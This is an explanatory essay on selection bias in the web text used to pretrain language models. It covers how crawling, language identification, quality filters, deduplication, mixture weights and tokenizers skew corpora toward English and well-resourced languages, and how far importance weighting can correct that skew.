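# Selection bias in undocumented pretraining data, and how far it can be audited or corrected after training

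## What is selection bias in a pretraining corpus, and what would correcting it require?

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this in a long first phase called pretraining, using a very large collection of text called the pretraining corpus. As the network processes the corpus, the training program adjusts its numerical parameters to make the text that actually came next slightly more probable. Most of the corpus comes from the web. The people who assemble such corpora usually publish little about how or why they chose the contents (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024, *An archival perspective on pretraining data*).

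Before the network processes any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. Developers measure training in tokens, and recent runs use trillions of them, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on building web corpora in many languages. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't been trained specifically to answer questions. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They can also use continued pretraining, which trains the base model on more raw text in bulk, with the same next-token objective, to teach it a language or a subject it handles badly.

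Languages differ enormously in how much text is available in them. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of language technology for Nigerian languages, counts 7,170 spoken languages and classes more than 90% of them as low-resource. A low-resource language is roughly one with little usable digital text, however many people speak it, but *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers that use the term and found limited consensus on what qualifies. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) prefers "low-resourced" because the shortage is a state a language can leave, as Arabic has, not a property of the language.

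### Biased relative to what?

Selection bias is a systematic difference between a collection and the population it should represent, caused by how items entered the collection. The idea comes from survey statistics but also applies to language models, whose pretraining corpus *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023) describes as a sample of documents drawn from the internet. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) distinguishes under-coverage, where part of the target population could never enter the sample, from over-coverage, where the sample can contain items from outside the target population.

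Both notions need a target population, meaning the body of text, speakers or users that the corpus should represent. Without one, a corpus is neither biased nor unbiased. In an invented example, the web holds 1,000,000 documents in language A and 100,000 in language B. A crawler and a set of filters together keep each A document with probability 0.5 and each B document with probability 0.05, which are called the inclusion probabilities. The corpus ends up with 500,000 documents in A and 5,000 in B, so B makes up 0.99% of it.

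If the target is all web text, B should make up 9.1% of the corpus, about nine times its current share. If the target is all speakers, and A has 60 million speakers and B has 40 million, B should make up 40%. A company that expects 5% of its users to write in B would aim for 5%, and a linguist who wants every language to count equally would aim for 50%. For a company that expects 1% of its users to write in B, the corpus already has the right share.

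Each of these targets has a drawback. All web text reflects existing inequalities of access and literacy, so a corpus could match it perfectly and still contain very little B. Counting speakers doesn't settle how to treat bilinguals or how many documents to include per speaker. Expected users is the natural commercial choice, but it is partly circular, since people tend not to use a product that handles their language badly. Equal treatment of languages gives a language spoken in one village the same weight as Mandarin.

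*Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) puts two of these targets on one scale. It sets the demand for technology in a language in proportion to n^τ, where n is the number of speakers and τ is a number between 0 and 1. Every speaker counts equally at τ = 1, and every language counts equally at τ = 0. The languages most worth improving include Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish when τ is near 1; Amharic, Bambara, Bengali and Yoruba at intermediate values; and small languages such as Itelmen, North Sami and Warlpiri when τ is near 0. *GlobalBench* (2023), a benchmark covering 6,671 languages, uses τ = 0.4 to find the most under-served ones. In the example, that value would give B a target share of 46%. It was chosen to strike a balance, which is a judgment that no measurement could have settled.

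Real figures have the same ambiguity. According to Slashdot's *Generative AI Systems Miss Vast Bodies of Human Knowledge, Study Finds*, a second-hand summary of an essay, Hindi makes up 0.2% of Common Crawl, a widely used archive of web pages, while Hindi speakers make up 7.5% of the world's population. Hindi's share of the archive is therefore nearly 40 times smaller than its speakers' share of the population. But it may not be smaller than Hindi's share of all web text, so the two percentages alone don't establish whether Hindi is underrepresented.

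*Measuring GEO Visibility* (Martinez, 2026), a survey about measuring AI search engines, distinguishes between changing a sample and changing the target population. If the population is fixed in advance, a different sample changes the estimate and perhaps its bias. If the weights define the population, changing them changes the target. Raising B from 0.99% to 9.1% therefore corrects a sampling error, while raising it further to 40% is a decision about whom the model is for.

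### Correction by weighting

Statisticians have a standard remedy for unequal inclusion, and it is simple. Count each included item in inverse proportion to its inclusion probability:

weight = 1 / inclusion probability

In the example, an A document gets a weight of 2 because it represents itself and one document the crawl missed. A B document gets a weight of 20 because it represents itself and nineteen missed documents. The weighted corpus then contains 500,000 × 2 = 1,000,000 units of A and 5,000 × 20 = 100,000 units of B, which returns B's share to 9.1%.

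Machine-learning researchers call the general method importance weighting. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines the weight as the ratio of how common a kind of item is in the target to how common it is in the training data. This definition also covers targets other than the population that was sampled. Kimura and Hino also state that, for the method to work, selection may depend on recorded features that can be used for weighting, but among items with the same values of those features it must not depend on the outcome of interest. The weighted average error over the selected items then equals, in expectation, the average error over the whole target.

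Correcting the bias therefore requires knowing the inclusion probabilities or estimating them well. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of item in the target population had some chance of being included.

Even when both hold, weighting makes estimates less precise. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is the number of equally weighted documents that would yield an average of about the same precision. For the two languages it comes to 1,100,000² / 4,000,000 = 302,500, down from 505,000 real documents. The loss grows steeply as the target mix moves further from the corpus's actual mix.

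| Target population | B's share of the target | Weight of a B document relative to an A document | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected users | 5% | 5.3 | about 434,000 |
| All web text | 9.1% | 10 | 302,500 |
| All speakers | 40% | 67 | about 30,600 |
| Every language equally | 50% | 100 | about 19,800 |

Kimura and Hino report that large weights make the method numerically unstable, and that errors can become excessive when selection bias is pronounced. One remedy they describe is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. If the example uses the square roots of its weights, it keeps an effective size of about 484,000, but B reaches only 3.1%. It is a separate question whether weights of this kind have much effect on a large neural network.

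B has at most 5,000 distinct documents in every row of the table. Giving them a weight of 20 has much the same effect as training on each one twenty times. Assuming 2,000 bytes per document, they total 10 megabytes of text. *Goldfish* (2024), which trained small single-language models for 350 languages, gives a sense of what a model can learn from that much text. When given the start of a sentence about goldfish, the model trained on 10 megabytes got stuck repeating "the best way", while the one trained on a gigabyte produced a sensible sentence about fish in the sea. A model that also trains on A may do better, since learning one language can help with another, but that help comes from A's documents, not from the weights on B's.

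### Why sheer size does not help

A common intuition is that a corpus of trillions of tokens must be close enough to everything. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why it fails. For any sample, however it arose, the gap between the sample average and the population average is exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population. ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the population between whether an item is in the sample and its value on that quantity. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the sample came about, provided the recorded values are right.

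Suppose the quantity is 1 for a document in B and 0 for a document in A, so that its average is B's share. Then ρ is −0.26, the middle factor is 1.09 and σ is 0.29. Their product is −0.081, which is the 8.1-point gap between B's share of the corpus (0.99%) and its share of the web (9.1%). Now suppose the developer doubles the crawl, keeping every A document and a tenth of the B documents. The corpus then contains 92% of the documents on this small web, but B's share of the corpus is still 0.99%. The middle factor has fallen to 0.30, while the correlation ρ has gone to −0.94, so the error is unchanged.

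Under random sampling, ρ is tiny, on the order of one over the square root of the population size, but it need not be that small in self-selected data. From survey data on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting that intention. Even with a correlation this small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would estimate Trump's share no better than a true random sample of about 400. The usual margin of error would still be calculated from all 2.3 million answers, so an analyst who relied on it would be too confident in a wrong estimate.

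Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, deliberately created selection bias in samples of AI conversations. Users had rated every response in the full set, and the samples included rejected responses at about twice the rate of the rest. With the full ratings, the researchers could compare each estimate with the true value. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and nominal 95% intervals covered the true value far less than 95% of the time.

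Pretraining minimises the average loss over the corpus, where loss is a score for how badly the model predicts. Suppose a half-trained model has a loss of 2.0 on A documents and 5.0 on B documents. B then contributes about 2% of the total loss, where it would contribute 20% if the corpus matched the web. Because the training objective is an average, the identity applies to it exactly. The model itself is not an average, and Meng leaves the extension to other kinds of quantity as an open problem. How much a skewed objective harms the finished model is a separate, empirical question.

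### Unknown probabilities and missing dialects

The discussion so far assumed that the inclusion probabilities, 0.5 and 0.05, were known, but for scraped text they generally are not. Meng points out that for virtually all large observational datasets, these probabilities are never known, even approximately. He adds that weighting is very sensitive to errors in them, because a small error in a small probability causes a large error in the weight.

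Someone who has the 505,000 documents and knows A's probability must still guess B's. A guess of 0.1 gives each B document a weight of 10 and B a corrected share of 4.8%, while a guess of 0.025 gives B a share of 16.7%. B's true share is 9.1%, but there is no way to tell from the documents which guess is better, because 5,000 documents could be a tenth of 50,000 or a fortieth of 200,000. Meng makes the same point about ρ, that a sample contains only included items and so holds no direct information about how inclusion relates to anything else.

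Correcting the bias also requires knowing how the probability of inclusion varies within a language, not just its average. Suppose B's 100,000 documents are 20,000 news articles and 80,000 pages of everyday conversation, and the filters keep one in five news articles and one in eighty conversation pages. That leaves 4,000 news articles and 1,000 conversation pages, so the overall probability is 0.05, as before. Weighting every document by 20 restores B's share of the corpus exactly, but news then makes up 80% of B's weighted total, compared with 20% before filtering.

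Information from outside the sample can help. *nonprobsvy* (Chrostowski, Chlebicki and Beręsewicz, 2025) describes software for this situation, which arises when a statistical office wants to use volunteer panels or administrative records. The methods estimate the missing probabilities by comparing the haphazard sample with known population totals, or with a smaller random sample that records the same background features. For a corpus, the equivalent would be an independent count of B's documents, or a random draw from them labelled by dialect and genre. The methods still assume that the recorded features account for the selection, and Kawano and colleagues stress that nobody can check such an assumption from the labelled sample alone.

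Weighting cannot correct for documents that had zero probability of being collected. Suppose 30,000 of B's documents are in a northern dialect that people write on one forum, and the forum blocks crawlers. All 5,000 collected documents then come from the other 70,000, each with a probability of one in fourteen. The correct weight for each is 14, which brings B to 6.5% of the corpus. Someone who knows B's true total can raise the weight to 20 and bring B to 9.1%, but northern text is still 0% of B when it should be 30%. A northern document would need a weight of 1/0, which is undefined, and the corpus contains no northern documents to weight.

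Survey researchers know the problem well. *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023) describes a web survey that only households with broadband can join. The rules for building a corpus can exclude material just as completely. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on WebText, which, according to Desai and colleagues, took pages that Reddit users had linked in posts with at least three points of approval. A page that nobody had linked there had no chance of being included.

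*Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) ties the harm this does to the size of the uncovered part and how much it differs from the rest. If northern speakers wrote exactly like the rest, the model would miss little of the language's grammar without them. But if a certain verb ending appears in 80% of northern documents and 10% of the others, its true rate in B is 31%, and every weighting of the corpus that treats B documents alike will estimate it at 10%.

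A dialect's absence from the corpus also doesn't prove that its documents had zero probability of being included, as Martinez notes about empty cells in general. A dialect with only 20 documents, each with a 5% chance of inclusion, would be missing from more than a third of corpora collected this way. Crawling again may pick up that dialect, but repeating the same crawl will never reach the blocked forum.

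### Who can do what

Three parties are in very different positions here. The developer holds the corpus and can count its documents by language and source, look up its own filters and train again with other weights. But many corpora start from Common Crawl, which a separate organisation collects, so a developer may know every rule in its own filter and still not know which pages the crawl never reached. In the example, the developer can get the 0.99% from its corpus but needs another source for the 9.1%.

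A downstream user who downloads an open model has its parameters and usually its tokenizer. (Parameters are also called weights, but they are unrelated to importance weights.) The user can run the model on any text, see the probability it gives to each token, and train it further. But the user can't directly apply the importance-weighting formula without the training documents, because the formula works by reweighting them.

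An outsider, such as a regulator or a journalist, can only query a model that runs on the developer's machines. Queries can show that the model writes B badly, but the reason is harder to determine, because the same clumsy sentences could come from too few B documents, the wrong kind of B documents, a tokenizer that suits B poorly, or fine-tuning only in A.

Most published criticism describes selection bias in undocumented pretraining data as difficult to audit or correct, not impossible. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) argues that the opacity of models complicates audits for bias, especially where a group was never in the training data. Desai and colleagues write that the silencing of marginalised groups by filters "may not be easily mitigated through downstream interventions." A stronger claim is that selection bias in an undocumented corpus can be neither audited nor rebalanced after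 the fact. Auditing and rebalancing need to be assessed separately, because the claim could be wrong about one and right about the other.

The audit claim is that, once a model exists, nobody can establish how far its corpus departed from the target population. The statistics support this for someone who has only the documents, but not for someone who also has an outside benchmark. Meng could calculate ρ for the 2016 polls because the true vote was known after the election. For the two parties without the corpus, much depends on how much of its composition can be inferred from the finished model.

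The repair claim is that no later training can give speakers of B what a representative corpus would have given them. If rebalancing means reweighting the old documents, the claim holds for text that had no chance of inclusion, such as text in the northern dialect. But fine-tuning and continued pretraining can add documents that the first corpus never had, which reweighting cannot do. The repair claim then depends on whether a model learns as much from text added later as it would have if it had seen the same text from the start.

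## Where does the skew toward well-resourced languages come from?

In the invented example, collection kept half of the web's A documents but only a twentieth of its B documents. In a real corpus, a gap that large can build up from smaller ones. A page is included only if a crawler finds it, a classifier recognises its language and a set of filters accepts it, so its inclusion probability is the product of its chances of passing each step. Suppose the crawler reaches 60% of A pages, the classifier recognises 95% of those, and the filters accept 88% of the recognised pages. An A page then has an inclusion probability of about 0.50. If the figures for B are 20%, 50% and 50%, a B page's probability is 0.05. The crawler's rate is three times as high for A as for B, and the rates at the two later steps are each less than twice as high, but the resulting inclusion probability is about ten times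 as high.

How much people publish in a language matters before any of this happens, and how heavily the developer samples the language matters afterwards.

### What people put online

Much of English's lead already exists on the web before any crawler runs. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, English was the language of 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, ahead of Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. The English share had barely changed in a year. Yet roughly 80% of people worldwide don't speak English, as Xue, Constant and colleagues noted in *mT5* (2020), a paper on a Google model for 101 languages.

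A count of websites is only a rough guide to the amount of text, partly because some sites publish in several languages. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism*, updated in April 2026, puts the share of multilingual sites at 15% overall and 33.7% among the million most visited. Languages and dialects that people mainly speak, or write only in private messages, are the most underrepresented at this stage, and no crawler or filter can supply the missing text.

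### How Common Crawl chooses pages

A small Californian nonprofit runs Common Crawl. Baack interviewed its director and its main crawl engineer about how the crawler picks pages for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (FAccT 2024). In August 2023, Common Crawl's database held 25 billion web addresses. The director said a monthly crawl stops at about three billion because going further down the ranking would bring in more junk.

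The ranking is based on each domain's harmonic centrality, a score that depends on how many other domains lead to it through links and how directly. In the standard formula, a domain one link away adds 1 to the score, one two links away adds 1/2, and one three links away adds 1/3. A national newspaper with 4,000 domains one link away and 100,000 two links away would get 54,000 from those alone, while a village news site with 3 and 200 would get 103. Each page takes its domain's score, which the crawler then raises if the page is new or hasn't been visited for a while. The monthly quota determines the cutoff, rather than a fixed minimum score. Domains with high scores are more likely to be included in the crawl, and more of their pages are included.

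The formula doesn't refer to language, but a site in a small language has fewer neighbouring sites that might link to it. Baack argues that the automated method makes text from digitally marginalised communities less likely to enter the archive. The crawler's servers are also in the United States, so multilingual sites tend to send them the English version. Some text has no chance of being collected because the sites that host it block the crawler. Facebook has long done so, and a growing number of publishers, including the New York Times, now block it from most or all of their pages. These sites are real counterparts of the forum that hid B's northern dialect.

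Common Crawl's crawl engineer told Baack that the archive covers a very small part of the internet, and that the common description of it as a copy of the internet is "absolutely not true". It isn't a random sample. About half of the addresses in each monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one, and the staff can't work out any page's chance of selection because they don't know how large the web is. Common Crawl says on its statistics page that it tries to make each monthly crawl representative and diverse, but it acknowledged in a post (Common Crawl, 2024) that its data has always been biased towards English.

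Keenable's automatically generated report, *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, gives the most recent language shares, based on the official statistics for a 2026 crawl. It lists 122 language codes that each account for less than 0.1% of pages. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, has 0.0127%, and Amharic, with about 35 million, has 0.0046%. The report gives no share for English. Baack wrote that most of the archive was English, but *FineWeb2*, which processed 96 crawls from 2013 to 2024, found that only about 40% of documents passed its test for English. That is no higher than English's share of websites. The comparison is loose because documents and websites are different units, but it doesn't suggest that the crawler favors English much beyond its share of the web as a whole.

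Common Crawl has started asking speakers of other languages for addresses of sites to crawl. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) reports that by September 2025, 67 people had made 266 contributions containing more than 4,700 addresses. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the effort is tiny compared with a crawl of three billion pages.

### Recognising the language

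The next program guesses the language of each page from its text and attaches a confidence score. The developer keeps the page if the score is above a threshold. If the classifier has no label for a language, pages in that language are either discarded or labeled as another language. CLD3, the classifier that Xue and colleagues used, distinguishes 107 languages and script variants, while GlotLID, which the FineWeb2 team chose, has labels for 1,880.

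Even a good language classifier does badly when one language is much rarer than a similar one. Suppose there are 10 million pages in a large language and 10,000 in a small relative. If the classifier mislabels 0.1% of the large language's pages as the small language and correctly labels 95% of the small language's pages, it labels 10,000 pages wrongly and 9,500 correctly as the small language. More than half of the pages with that label are then in the wrong language. On a test set with equal numbers of pages in both languages, the same label would be right 99.9% of the time.

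Real collections show the same effect. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in mC4, the multilingual corpus that Xue and colleagues built from Common Crawl, were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the rest weren't language at all. The FineWeb2 team found that for some small languages related to a large one, pages in the wrong language could make up more than 90% of the collection.

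Raising the threshold removes many of these errors. When Chung and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 0.95, mC4 lost 6.1% of its documents overall, but 86% of those labelled Welsh, 85% of those labelled Sindhi and 84% of those labelled Luxembourgish. They inspected several hundred examples and found clearly fewer mislabelled documents. But a high threshold can also remove text that really is in the language, because a classifier is rarely confident about a language that has a close relative. When the FineWeb2 team trained models on text selected at different thresholds, Arabic and Russian models did best above 0.8, while Swahili models did best at about 0.3. So the team set each language's threshold one standard deviation below its median score, within limits of 0.3 and 0.9.

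About a third of their roughly 1,900 languages still looked badly contaminated. For each of these, they kept only documents containing words that are common in that language and rare in others. This rule was too strict for English-based pidgins, which share most of their words with English, so the team also kept pages whose addresses mentioned the language. In a manual check of three languages, the extra step raised the share of correctly labelled documents by almost 30% in some cases.

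Some corpora then drop small languages completely. Xue and colleagues left out every language with fewer than 10,000 pages. FineWeb2 has no such minimum and covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents. In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. The FineWeb2 team says this is because there is little else online in many of these languages, and because the classifier was often trained on Bible translations to recognize them. It may therefore miss a chat or a recipe in a language if scripture was its only training text for that language.

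### Quality filters

Many of the filters meant to remove menus, error messages, spam and pornography use rules of thumb that developers worked out for English. The English corpus C4 dropped lines that didn't end in an English punctuation mark, which would have deleted much ordinary text in other scripts. For mC4, Xue and colleagues instead required at least three lines of 200 characters or more. This rule works across scripts, but it excludes short posts and conversations in every language, and 200 characters is a much longer passage in Chinese than in English.

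Lists of banned words can also remove much of a language's text, even when the language has many speakers and plenty of text online. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a banned term can turn up by accident inside harmless ones. When Chung and colleagues removed from mC4's lists every term that had filtered out more than 10% of a language's documents, the Chinese collection more than doubled in size.

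The FineWeb2 team tried to fit the filtering rules to each language. A limit on average word length, for example, has to be lower for Chinese than for German. They compared several ways of adapting the English limits, such as setting each limit to remove the same fraction of text as in English, or to remove 10% of a reference collection such as the language's Wikipedia. To choose between these methods, they trained 207 models, each on 29 billion tokens of one of nine languages (Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish). In later runs on 350 billion tokens, the chosen filters noticeably improved benchmark scores in all nine. Most of the dataset's languages are very small, and none of those was tested. Benchmark scores also don't show whether the filters kept a language's full range of dialects and styles.

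### Selection within one language

Filters can also treat varieties of the same language differently. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 open, mostly English corpora for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak. Using a classifier, they estimated that it made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in most of the corpora, far below African Americans' share of the US population. In FineWeb-Edu, which is filtered to keep only educational text, the estimate was 0.0009%.

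C4 exists both with and without its banned-word filter, so the filter's effect can be calculated from the audit's counts. The filter reduces the whole corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 8%, but it reduces the documents classified as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automatic filters on web text, and 13 of them were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

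The classifier is a weak point in these results. Three native speakers read a sample of the C4 documents it had selected. They found features of the dialect in 45% of those it had rated 50 to 60% likely to be in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it had rated above 90%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true share of dialect text could therefore be lower than the audit's figures. It could also be higher, because the method misses documents that use the dialect only in places. Part of the 37% loss is also text that only resembles the dialect.

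The audit also found problems with the text that remained after filtering. Annotators judged 51% of the C4 documents in which they saw the dialect unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in marketing. Weighting such documents more heavily would raise the dialect's apparent share and give a model more imitation to learn from. Most of the filters kept transcripts of natural speech more often than lyrics or tweets, but such transcripts are rare online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may therefore matter more than the filters.

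Filters can select by subject as well as by dialect. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four pretraining filters on English sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or regional origin. They compared rates only among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the rates are not the chance that a filter would remove a randomly chosen mention. The list of sexual terms used for C4 flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 99.3% of those mentioning Central Americans, while two filters based on trained classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4% of the same sentences. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. Which groups are filtered out most therefore depends heavily on which filter a developer picks.

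Two linguistics students judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. The researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the figure may differ for flagged text in general.

### Removing and restoring duplicates

The same article or prayer can appear on thousands of pages. Developers usually remove near-copies, because repeated text wastes training time and can make a model worse. The FineWeb2 team used a method called MinHash, which summarises each document's five-word sequences as 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. If s is the proportion of sequences that the documents share, the chance of a match is

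1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance that the program identifies two documents as duplicates is about 5% when they share half of their sequences, 77% when they share three quarters, and almost 100% when they share nine tenths. The program keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates. Removing duplicates generally improved the team's models, but the effect varied widely between languages and had no visible relation to how much text a language had.

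The team also recorded the size of each cluster and used it to bring some repetition back, a step they call rehydration. In French and most of the other languages they checked, their quality filters removed unusually many documents that had appeared either only once or a huge number of times. Documents with a moderate number of copies seemed best. The team therefore repeated documents ten times if their cluster size had the lowest removal rate, kept a single copy if the rate was above average, and interpolated for rates in between. Scores rose again after this step.

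Models trained on FineWeb2 beat those trained on earlier multilingual collections in 11 of 14 languages, five of which were not used to design the pipeline. In some languages, a collection that specialists had built by hand for that language did better than FineWeb2. Rehydration changes which documents count most within a language but doesn't shift weight between languages. Unlike the importance weights described earlier, its weights favour documents that resemble good training text, whether or not the crawl under-collected them.

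### Choosing the mixture weights

The developer finally decides what share of training to draw from each language, which is called its mixture weight. If the model simply reads the corpus as it stands, the small languages almost vanish. The usual remedy is temperature sampling, which sets

share of a language = n^(1/T) / (sum of n^(1/T) over all languages)

where n is the amount of text in the language and T is the temperature. At T = 1 each language keeps its share of the corpus. As T rises the shares move closer together, and for very large T they become equal. Xue and colleagues used an exponent, 1/T, of 0.3, which corresponds to a temperature of 3.33.

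If a corpus has 1 trillion tokens in a large language and 1 billion in a small one, the small language's natural share is 0.1%. Sampling with an exponent of 0.3 reduces the ratio between the two from 1,000 to 1,000^0.3, or about 7.9, so the small language gets 1 / (1 + 7.9), or about 11.2%, of the training tokens. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, about 112 billion come from a collection of 1 billion, so the model trains on every document in the small language about 112 times.

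| Rule | Small language's share of training | Times the model reads each of its documents |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent 1 (as in the corpus) | 0.1% | 1 |
| Exponent 0.7 | 0.8% | 8 |
| Exponent 0.3 | 11% | 112 |
| Exponent 0 (equal shares) | 50% | 500 |
| UniMax, at most 1 reading | 0.1% | 1 |
| UniMax, at most 10 readings | 1% | 10 |

A model learns less each time it rereads the same text, so an 11% share made of repeats helps much less than 11% of fresh text. UniMax, a method from Chung and colleagues, limits repetition. It works from the smallest language to the largest, giving each an equal share of the remaining training budget. If that share would require reading a language's text more than N times, the language gets exactly N readings and UniMax divides the rest of the budget among the remaining languages. Languages with plenty of text end up with equal shares. In the two-language example,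 a limit of one reading gives the small language no boost.

Chung and colleagues tested the rules on mC4, where English has over 92,000 times as many characters as Yoruba, the smallest language. At the usual temperature of 3.33, a trillion-token run repeats the text in the smallest languages more than 100 times. On TyDi QA, a set of questions that native speakers wrote in several languages, UniMax scored 83.1 in one of the longer runs, against 82.8 for that temperature and 81.2 for T = 1. Its lead over the usual temperature was small in that run, but UniMax came out ahead at all three model sizes in the main experiments. At T = 1, English took up 47.7% of training, yet the largest model did only 1% better in English than a UniMax model that spent about 1% of its training on it. Chung and colleagues think that learning the other languages had helped with English. All the models had extra training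 on TyDi QA questions before the test, which may have narrowed the gap.

Mixture weights can make a language's share of training very different from its share of the corpus. Xue and colleagues list 2,733 billion tokens of English in mC4 and 0.3 billion of Javanese, a ratio of about 9,000 to 1. In the training mix, English had a share of 5.67% and Javanese 0.43%, a ratio of about 13 to 1. Training on a trillion tokens would have covered only about 2% of the English text, but all of the Javanese about 14 times.

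*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites another paper for the claim that mC4 has only 600,000 tokens of Javanese. The original table lists 0.6 million Javanese pages, so somebody probably mistook pages for tokens. The correct token count is 500 times higher, but Javanese is still very scarce in mC4 for a language with tens of millions of speakers.

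### From open corpora to closed ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from corpora that anyone can download. Deas and colleagues say they couldn't examine the data behind models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Some causes of the skew should apply to any company that trains on web text, whatever it discloses. It can't collect text that nobody has published, and its language classifier will also produce many false matches for rare languages.

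Other findings about Common Crawl and C4 are harder to apply to closed corpora. Baack reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have their own crawlers, which may rank pages differently and be blocked by different sites. A company that owns a social network could in principle train on conversations that Common Crawl doesn't collect. Developers of closed corpora may also use filters that are better or worse than C4's word list.

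Trends in open data are also uncertain evidence about closed data. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2025) traced nearly 4,000 public datasets from 1990 to 2024, over which time the number of languages rose to more than 600. They measured how evenly the data was spread using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every language has the same amount and close to 1 when one language has nearly everything. Since 2013, the spread across languages had not become significantly more even in either text or speech. The spread across language families had become more even, but only in text. New languages came mostly from a few large projects, while most new datasets still covered a single language. The text datasets in this audit were for fine-tuning, not pretraining, and Longpre and colleagues say they can't tell how far private datasets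 fill the gaps.

Mixture weights are the hardest part of a closed corpus to guess, because they can't be inferred from the public crawl. mC4 had 9,000 times as much English as Javanese, but anyone who assumed the same ratio in the model's training mix would have overestimated it by a factor of almost 700.

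## How does the skew become part of the model?

A language's share of the training text affects the model in two ways. It shapes the tokenizer, which the developer builds before pretraining and normally leaves fixed, and it determines how much of pretraining goes towards predicting text in that language. Text in other languages can only partly make up for a small share.

### More tokens for the same sentence

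Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding, which Churchill and Skiena (2026) describe in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*. A program starts with single characters or bytes and finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text. It joins them into a new token, counts again, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. Given only the words "she shakes shoes", it would first join s and h, which occur together three times, and then e and s, which do so twice.

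The program fills a single vocabulary with pairs from every language, joining the most frequent pairs first. Suppose the sample is 99% language A and 1% language B. A pair that makes up 0.1% of A's neighbouring pairs accounts for 0.099% of the whole sample, while a pair that makes up 5% of B's accounts for only 0.05%. The program joins the A pair first, even though the B pair is fifty times as common in B as the A pair is in A. By the time the vocabulary is full, many common words in A are single tokens, while most words in B are still in pieces. Many tokenizers split characters missing from the vocabulary into bytes, and a single Telugu or Amharic character takes three bytes.

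Churchill and Skiena measured the result on 997 English sentences with translations into 200 languages. They divided each translation's token count by that of the English original. The table gives the average ratio for three generations of OpenAI tokenizers.

| Language | GPT-2 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Hindi | 7.5 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| Telugu | 13.2 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
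| Shan (Myanmar) | 19.1 | 15.3 | 8.1 |

The vocabulary grew from 50,000 to 200,000 tokens over these generations, and languages with many speakers gained the most. Amharic text still took 5.9 times as many tokens as English in GPT-4o.

A low ratio can mean that the tokenizer is losing text rather than encoding it efficiently. T5, a Google model from 2019, had a ratio of 0.29 for Chinese, which Churchill and Skiena interpret as efficiency. But their breakdown of T5's vocabulary lists only ten characters that take three bytes, as Chinese characters do. The tokenizer probably replaced most of each sentence with a symbol for unknown text. If so, the model couldn't distinguish one Chinese sentence from another.

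Newer tokenizers still differ widely in how many tokens they need for the same text. *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (Signe, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) compared several with small tokenizers built for one language each. On the same Telugu sentences, Alibaba's Qwen3 tokenizer needed 6.3 times as many tokens as the dedicated Telugu one, and Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer needed 1.6 times as many. In English, both needed slightly fewer tokens than the dedicated tokenizer. The worst result was in Sinhala, where the tokenizer of TinyAya, a multilingual model, needed 9.1 times as many tokens as the dedicated one.

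Text in these scripts doesn't inherently need many tokens. Signe and colleagues also built an ordinary shared tokenizer for 21 languages, including Telugu and Sinhala, from the same text as the dedicated ones. It needed slightly fewer tokens than the dedicated tokenizers in all six of the less well-served languages they tested, but it had a very large vocabulary of 384,000 tokens and few languages to cover. A tokenizer for hundreds of languages has far less room in its vocabulary for each, so the developer has to decide which languages get that room.

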